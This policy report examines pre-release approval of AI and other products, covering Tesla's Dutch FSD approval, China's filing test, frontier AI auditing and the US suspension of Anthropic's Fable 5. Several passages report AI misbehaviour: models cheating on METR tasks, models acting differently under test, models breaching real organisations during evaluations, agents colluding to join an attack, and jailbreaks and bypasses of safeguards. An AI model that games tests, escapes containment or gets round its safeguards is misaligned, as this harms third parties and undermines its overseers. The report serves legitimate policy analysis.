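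Between those statements and the autumn, journalists raised doubts about both the evidence and the review. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had given the Dutch and Swedish authorities statistics that rested on invalid comparisons and exaggerated the system's safety. According to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026), the RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had verified the data it relied on. Gore-Langton's *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026) reported that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. Reuters' report and the RDW's account could both be true, because the RDW may have received misleading statistics but based its decision on better data.

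*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails, obtained by Reuters, in which Tesla pressed the RDW during the review. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told the RDW that the company's leaders would "measure the goodwill" of the authority by whether vehicle tests began that month. Manufacturers in Europe pay for these reviews, and in April 2025 Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for five months of work. It said it would withhold payment until it got an hourly account of each RDW employee's time on the project. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector present, and the RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely.

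A public authority can therefore face some of the same pressure as a private auditor paid by its client. The emails do not show that the RDW skipped a necessary test or that the system is unsafe. Remote observation may be adequate for some tests, and a company is entitled to question an invoice.

The system's record so far looks good but is weak evidence of safety. The RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but its statement did not define "relevant". In late November the RDW had still not needed to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). The safer European countries have very roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, which implies about 0.12 deaths in 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving.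 If the system were five times as dangerous, the expected number would be 0.6, and the chance of seeing no deaths would still be about 55%. Less serious crashes are more common, so figures on them would be more informative, but the public does not have them.

Evidence from the United States is also inconclusive. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* on two fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons. The RDW says the European software differs too much from the American version for a direct comparison.

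The Dutch authority, the RDW, has kept more control over later changes than California had over Cruise. Tesla must report every month instead of once a year, and the RDW tests updates before Tesla can send them to cars. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* describes one such update from November 2026, which warns distracted drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour. Some changes came from other countries. Drivers could originally set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, but a compromise between Tesla and Germany reduced this to 10%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

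By then, ten other countries had recognised the Dutch approval. Some looked at the system themselves. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), started from the Dutch approval and assessed how safe the system would be in Finnish conditions. But all 11 countries rely to some extent on one authority's tests, and a buyer may mistake their acceptance for 11 separate investigations. A committee of EU countries may vote on 15 December on whether to extend the approval to the whole bloc, which needs the support of 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. TechCentral.ie cites the Danish road authority as saying that if the committee refuses, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, and so will the others.

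### China's test before launch

China's rules cover a product much more like Heron. Under measures from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is legally a filing, but officials test the service and can withhold the filing number, so in practice it resembles a deployment licence.

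The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks to test for, in five groups. The first contains eight kinds of forbidden content, including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism and pornography. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial violations such as theft of trade secrets, harm to people's rights or health, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

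The assessor needs three banks of questions: at least 2,000 that might provoke a risky answer, at least 500 that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The third bank exists because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything that mentions politics. It must include questions about China's political system, history and heroes. The standard sets the size and coverage of the banks and requires monthly updates, but it does not supply the questions.

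| What the assessor checks | Amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 random items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |

The sample sizes in the last two rows and the 95% pass mark come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source. Tech Jacks Solutions also says that the standard is formally only a recommendation but becomes nearly compulsory when regulators rely on it.

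The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a score of 90% does not mean that a tenth of everyday answers are dangerous. The greater weakness is that the pass mark is an average. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 on danger to someone's physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000, a service could fail all 20 and lose only one percentage point. The set of questions that the model must refuse has to cover violence and terrorism, but not danger to health. The list of risks also has no separate entry for helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

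Companies that have to pass the test, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped to write it, along with universities and state bodies. The companies' engineers presumably know better than most officials how such models fail, but the companies also have an interest in a test that their models can pass.

DeepSeek's chatbot had to go through the filing because it is open to the public in China. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that tested DeepSeek's models and American models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

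The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American ones. This is a different kind of result, because the Chinese authorities want models to follow the official line and would fail one that described the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square frankly. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an earlier version of the rules, already mixed two kinds of risk. Its American translators distinguish risks that other countries also recognise, such as leaks of personal data, from those specific to Chinese censorship. A single pass rate combines both, so a service could do well mainly because its political filter is good.

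The American result shows at least that a company can complete the filing and also release a model that anyone can download and easily turn to harmful uses. It cannot show how well the filing itself works, because the centre tested copies of the models on its own computers, without whatever filters DeepSeek adds to its service in China, and did so before the 2025 standard came into force. The US government also has an interest in making a Chinese competitor look bad, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

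### From narrow products to general-purpose models

Approving a frontier model poses some of the same problems as approving a robotaxi or a scan reader. The developer can change the software after the review, and the authority will often first hear about an accident from the developer. People will also use the model in ways the reviewer never saw. Such uses already cause trouble with medical devices that have one stated purpose, and Heron's customers could find thousands of uses for its model.

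Narrow products are easier to judge because they have a defined job. A reviewer can compare a scan reader's answers with later biopsies, and the RDW could compare Teslas with and without the system. No such comparison covers everything Heron might do. Tumours also don't change in response to the software's answers, whereas a criminal using Heron will try one wording after another until something works. A test with fixed questions can miss the wording that works, as the DeepSeek result suggests.

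The 510(k) approach would suit Heron especially badly. It depends on the new product raising no new kind of safety question, but developers build new frontier models to do things that the old ones could not. The FDA can approve some software changes in advance, but only those that the manufacturer can describe. According to The Medical Futurist, the agency had authorised no device that uses generative AI by September 2026, so none of the 1,614 devices on its list works like Heron.

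## Can an outside authority yet judge a frontier AI model?

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the emeritus professor Gary Marcus called for a regulator like the FDA to weigh the risks and benefits of AI systems before large-scale release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked in *An FDA for AI?* whether such a regulator could do its job. Daniel Carpenter also led the research on FDA deadlines.

FDA-style approval works only if the regulator knows what the product is, who makes it, whether the required tests took place and which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, but they don't claim it never will.

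### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug is a particular molecule, so the experiences of thousands of patients are all evidence about the same product. But Heron's developer can retrain it, a hospital can adapt it to its own records, and a software firm can build a program around it that lets it plan and use tools. Any of these changes can alter the risk. If ten hospitals each report an accident with their own version, the authority may not know whether the reports are about the same product.

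It is also unclear who should apply for permission. The hospital decides which safeguards to add and what Heron can do with patients' records, so its choices may matter as much as the developer's. But the hospital has less expertise than the developer and lacks most of the developer's information about the model.

Drug regulators usually know roughly what could go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, so there are standard ways to measure liver damage, estimate its probability and predict its effect on the patient. For frontier AI, people can list some possible disasters but often cannot attach probabilities to them, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, to the stress tests that check whether a bank could survive a crisis. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe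 enough fall in house prices. Heron's testers could be equally thorough and still leave out the scenario that matters.

The harm from AI can also spread beyond the people who chose to use it. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without endangering anyone, whereas a thief could steal and use a model that an authority had refused to license. A developer in another country might also release a similar model under looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters much more for AI than for drugs. They don't assume that countries will compete to weaken their rules, since European drug regulation was once looser than American but later moved towards it.

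Even in medicine, regulators struggle to get companies to do the required tests. Companies had promised 85 further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 by 2013. Bank supervision is much more intensive, and no authority watches AI developers that closely. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators collect hundreds of figures on each large bank every quarter.

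### What could carry over

Some features of drug regulation might suit AI. Training a frontier model is expensive, so there may be few enough developers for an authority to know them all. Training also takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice a large unreported run. Both advantages would shrink if better algorithms made dangerous models cheap to train.

Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because their newest products tend to be the most profitable and they will need its approval again. The same should be true of AI developers, who release new models even more often. But this incentive works only if the authority can tell when a developer has misled it.

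Carpenter and Ezell's most practical suggestion is to start with lighter rules and learn from them. The American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect products already on sale and remove them. From 1938, companies had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, and from 1962 they also had to show that it worked. In the meantime, scientists developed better trials and statistics. An authority could learn what to test for by registering AI models and collecting reports of incidents before it has to decide on licences.

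But the first serious AI incident might be a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that some harms could be hard to recover from, which is an argument for adopting strict rules before anyone knows how to write them well. They think perhaps the biggest obstacle to an AI version of the FDA is the lack of established warning signs of catastrophic risk.

### What a licence would have to establish

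To license Heron on good grounds, an authority would need evidence for several claims:

- The evaluators tested the version that customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards.
- The tests covered the abilities that could do serious harm.
- The evaluators got Heron to perform as well as a determined criminal could.
- The safeguards hold up when people try to get round them.
- The remaining risk is below a level that the authority has decided to accept.

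The third claim is particularly hard to support. If Heron breaks into a test network, the evaluators know that it can, but if it fails, they may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. IFP, a think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, so evaluators have to experiment to find the set-up in which it performs best. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed because the question was flawed. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

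The value of a clean result therefore depends on how likely the test is to find the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Heron has a certain dangerous ability, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the ability 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that Heron has it to 1.1%. If the test would detect it half the time, the chance falls to 5.3%. If the test would detect it 10% of the time, the chance is still 9.1%, and the authority has learned almost nothing. For an ability that nobody has seen in any model, evaluators can only guess how likely the test is to detect it.

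Even a good test can miss rare failures. If evaluators try 300 times to get past Heron's safeguards and never succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, criminals who made 10,000 similar attempts might succeed about 100 times. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the evaluators would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. They would also have to assume that criminals were no more inventive than the evaluators.

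Tests of agents can also mislead because an agent can reach the right result by doing something dangerous. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether it booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. He said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

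### A floor where a licence needs a ceiling

METR's "time horizon" is one of the best-known measures of what AI agents can do. It is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

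That result helps show whether the model can work alone for a long time, but a licence needs evidence of what the model cannot do. An authority could not use a test that stops being reliable at 16 hours to rule out an ability to complete week-long tasks. METR could add longer tasks, but they take longer to write and to check against human performance, and the next model may be too capable for them as well.

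In June 2026, METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. METR got three very different time horizons for the model depending on how it scored the cheating, and did not consider any of them robust.

The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluators leave out the tasks on which it cheated. A rule that required extra safeguards above 50% would apply under the last two methods but not the first.

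No single method is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the work done properly. But an authority worried about hacking could underestimate the danger that way, because a model that finds a flaw in a test may also be good at finding flaws in other software. The authority would have to choose the method before it saw the results, or the developer could argue for whichever one gave the more convenient answer.

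### What an auditor could claim

An authority needs to know more about a developer than its model's test results. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, reviewed the state of outside assessments of AI companies at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Only a few got to see a model early or look at internal documents. The companies' reports often left out how the evaluators had done the tests, and sometimes did not name the evaluators.

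The assessments also covered systems only at one point in time, and companies often updated those systems without giving outsiders the access to assess them again. Most of the work examined what models could do or tended to do, and little of it examined how companies made safety decisions. An evaluator could therefore assess a model correctly but still misjudge the company. It might examine the best-behaved product while staff used a riskier version internally. The company might also protect its public service well but store the model insecurely, so a thief could get a copy without any of the safeguards.

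The four levels of assurance that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes would tell readers of an audit how far they can rely on it.

| Level | Work involved | What the auditor could claim | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system | Standard tests found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
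| 2 | Several months, with internal records, staff interviews and some access to the model's inner workings | The company's own test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years of continuous oversight with full access | The company has done no secret training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
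| 4 | Constant verification, including checks on the computer hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. Many of the contributors work for organisations that carry out AI assessments or would otherwise benefit from more of them, but they say plainly what each level would miss.

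Only level 1 was achievable when they wrote, and they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first examples. They expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets, and thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 with heavy investment. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Washington's 30-day review leaves time only for level 1.

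Their example of a level 1 conclusion is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That conclusion is based on three weeks of testing, and four months might have turned up such evidence. Levels 1 and 2 are also designed to find mistakes and carelessness more than fraud. A company as determined to deceive its auditor as the breast implant maker PIP could probably pass either level.

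None of the example conclusions is that a model is safe to release. At level 2, for instance, an auditor could confirm that Heron's developer had followed its own release rules, but those rules might be too weak. With higher assurance, the authority would be surer of the facts, but it would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Tests that reached real companies

An evaluation can itself do harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

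OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face the same month also began in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

These were failures of test design as well as worrying behaviour by the models. Anyone testing whether a model can break into computers should assume that it might succeed, and make sure that it can't reach other people's computers. A competent reviewer of the test plan would have asked how the evaluators had cut the test off from the internet, whether any target shared a name or address with a real organisation, and whether the agents could communicate with one another. They would also have asked who was watching and how quickly the test could be stopped.

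Approving the plan might not have been enough, because an engineer can set up the test environment wrongly even when the plan correctly describes a sealed one. A reviewer who reads only the plan couldn't tell. To catch the mistake, someone would have to try to reach the outside world from inside the environment shortly before the test begins. This takes technical skill but little time, and the reviewer doesn't need to know how dangerous the model is.

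A rule modelled on Article 60 of the EU's AI Act would probably not have helped. Article 60 requires approval for some tests in real-world conditions, but the people running these tests never meant them to affect the real world. A rule based on how much damage an escape could do would cover such tests better than one based on where the developer intended to run them.

### The American testing centre

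In the United States, the obvious candidate to judge Heron is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which tests models before release when developers agree. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Two directors left the centre in 2026. The first, a former Anthropic researcher, served for only days in April. Associated Press reports that he was fired, while *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story reprinted by Hindustan Times, says the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed his departure to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head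 of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, then became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

In June, officials putting Trump's executive order into effect ordered the centre to stop publishing its assessments, and the halt was still in force in November. The centre continued to test models internally, so its staff may be as skilled as before, but outsiders can no longer check their methods as they could with the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek.

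The White House has also taken more control of the centre. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Two former officials told Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think the change could bring the centre more influence and money, and a White House official said it would fix coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings. No public evidence shows that it has done so, but interference would be hard to detect in a secret assessment.

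### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts it at $15 million. Both figures are right, but only the second includes loan money. Congress provided $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and a government technology fund lent the centre another $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026. Sexton's source, IFP, adds half of the loan to the 2026 money.

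Both sums are small for the work involved. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre spent nothing on computing or anything else. The $10 million from Congress would pay for at most ten audits at level 2.

| Budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| US centre, money from Congress for 2026 | $10 million |
| US centre, including the loan | $15 million |
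| White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a basic centre | $26 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the centre's assigned tasks | $84 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, implied by Associated Press | About $80 million |

Other estimates of the centre's needs are of the same order as IFP's higher figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67 million to $155 million a year for an enlarged centre, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. Sexton and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, each ask for at least $100 million. The institute also complains, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, that no statute authorises the centre. These groups disagree about much else in politics, so their agreement is some evidence that the centre is underfunded.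 But all of them are advocates, and none has shown how many more dangerous models a larger centre would catch.

The British institute has roughly eight times as much money as Congress gave the American centre, or five times as much if the loan is included. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match what Britain spends as a share of total government spending. That comparison exaggerates the gap in what the two bodies can do, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a larger government. The British institute is better placed to judge Heron, if the developer allows it to.

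More money would not automatically get information to the people who make decisions. According to IFP, the American agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, even though the model's hacking abilities were the main concern. Sexton describes a similar problem with the export control order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. The order followed from that report rather than from a systematic evaluation. Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, faced no such order. Officials may have had good reasons for the difference, but they did not publish any.

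### Leaving the judgement to private auditors

The government could instead license private auditors to examine frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours private audits under public supervision, because governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with new models. Splitting the work among several organisations would also make it harder for a president to control the results. But a government agency could more easily use classified information, which may matter for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

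Two American proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, would rely on independent verification organisations of this kind. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton notes that neither proposal requires anyone, public or private, to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

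## When does prior approval block the wrong things?

An approver can also do harm by refusing what it should approve, by taking too long, or by refusing arbitrarily, with no rule or evidence to support the decision. An arbitrary refusal does damage even when it is right, because other developers can't learn from it what would have been acceptable. Critics made all three complaints in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to switch off a model that the public had been using for three days.

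### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model that month. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

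| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers got round Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials tell Anthropic by telephone to withdraw both models within 90 minutes |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable |
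| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The 90-minute figure comes from an Anthropic source and refers to the telephone call. The written order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days after the suspension began, and users got Fable back the next day.

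According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the danger. Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's findings also comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that Amazon's researchers had worded requests so that Fable identified several software vulnerabilities, and that it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

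Two weeks of negotiation followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to the company that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes a public post in which he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Executive Order 14409 had ruled out mandatory licences ten days before the suspension.

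### An export licence for a chatbot

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one without first making a public rule. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed this letter and that no such review was required. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review.

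The order's legal basis is doubtful. American export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Fable's users receive only its answers, not its code or parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners from every country. The department could reply that access amounts to a transfer of technology, because a foreign laboratory might question Fable millions of times and train a copy on the answers.

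*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. It noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. No court settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

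### A justified stop or a poorly founded one

The government's defenders can argue that officials had a warning from a credible company and no time to find out how far the problem went. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. If criminals had used Fable to break into a power company that weekend, nobody could have undone the damage. A temporary stop can be reasonable under those conditions even if the alarm turns out to be false. The new classifier also partly supports Sacks's complaint, because it shows that Anthropic could block the technique once it tried.

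Anthropic replied that stopping Fable kept almost nothing from attackers, because several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. One of these was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government has little control over. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions network defenders would ask. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter calling for Fable's return, according to CyberScoop.

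Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces the disagreement to two possible tests for restricting a model. Officials could ask whether the model lets an adversary do something existing tools do not, or they could ask only whether it has a dangerous ability. Fable might be restricted under the second test but not the first. The second is easier to apply and allows officials to act before an ability spreads, but it could justify restricting nearly every frontier model. The government never said publicly which test it was using.

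Some also suspect that the export order had political motives. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and officials told Politico that the order was a last resort, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Fable. A political motive would not settle whether the order was justified, since a president with a grudge against a company could still be right about its product.

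Several facts that would help settle it are not public:

- What the government's own assessment found. Kessler testified that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre as the body that does such work, but gave no results.
- Whether anyone had misused the bypass. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported official concern about China. According to Nolan, officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but the basis for this was unclear and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.
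- What standard Fable had to meet before it could return.

On the public evidence, the order looks poorly justified. Anthropic is an interested party, but its claim about weaker models is specific enough for others to check, and an outside expert who read the report broadly agreed with the company. Anthropic also says the government's testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, that finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw. A secret assessment could change this conclusion.

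The people harmed by a false refusal are usually hard to identify, but Fable's users knew what they had lost. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. Nobody appears to have measured the harm. Some smaller harm remains after the settlement, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. These false refusals attract less attention because they block individual requests rather than the whole model.

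### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

In a milder case the same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first offered the model to a small group of vetted partners. No order required this, but an administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

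A staged release can be a sensible compromise between approval and refusal. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, it makes sense for the companies that maintain important software to get it before criminals do. But officials then decide which companies get a head start on their competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). A bank left off the list could not tell whether officials thought it was insecure, had overlooked it or preferred its rival.

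The government also treated the two cases inconsistently. It let OpenAI keep GPT-5.6 available to selected partners, but for two weeks it did not let Anthropic do the same with Mythos 5. Differences between the models may have justified this, but there was no published rule that another developer could use to plan its own launch.

### When approval stops the audit

Approval rules can also block the tests that would show whether a product is safe. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until American authorities had judged the models secure. Bloomberg later reported, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that Anthropic had not shared the latest version of Mythos with the institute or explained why.

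A government has some reason to want to examine an unreleased model before others do. The model might have dangerous abilities that nobody has found yet, and a spy could steal information from any additional organisation that has access. But the British institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests such models, and its staff might notice something the Americans had missed.

Making the British institute wait could have the same effect as excluding it. Suppose the American review takes 30 days and the institute needs 20 working days, or about four weeks. Both could finish within 30 days if they worked at the same time. If the institute had to wait for the American review to end, it would finish after about 58 days, and a developer eager to launch might release the model before then.

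The British government announced in October that the institute would again get models before release. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, but the US government had already changed its position once and could do so again. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

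The Fable order, as written, had a similar side effect. It barred British evaluators and the foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have been needed to fix the fault, and it did not exempt safety testing.

### Researchers who need a company's permission

Independent researchers often need approval from the developer. A researcher who wants to find out whether Heron will help with fraud has to ask it for that help, which probably breaks the terms of service. The developer can then respond to embarrassing findings by closing the researcher's account or threatening to sue.

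*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two commitments by developers as a remedy. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow accepted practice for disclosing flaws. This would replace prior approval with a judgement afterwards about how the researcher behaved. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would not suspend researchers' accounts for such testing. It could let an outside body, such as a university, decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal.

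The proposal would let a researcher start without asking the company she might embarrass. The risk is that criminals would claim to be researchers, since at first both send the same requests. The proposal deals with this partly by withholding protection from anyone who causes harm or ignores the disclosure rules. That works better when a test produces rude replies than when it produces instructions for making a pathogen, because those instructions are harmful as soon as the model gives them.

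Progress since then has been patchy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of AI research from the law against breaking digital locks, because it thought the researchers' problems came mainly from other sources, such as terms of service. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to adopt.

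After the suspension, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting ways round Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Such a programme lets researchers report a finding, but it doesn't necessarily let them publish it. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that organisations without a relationship with a developer often cannot get full access to its models.

### Delay, favouritism and large companies

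Before the Fable order, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed compulsory approval. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that developers work in cycles of months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. He expects companies to compete for officials' favour instead of improving their products, and foreign developers to keep releasing models that anyone can download. He would rather the government gave its testing centre more money to work with developers voluntarily.

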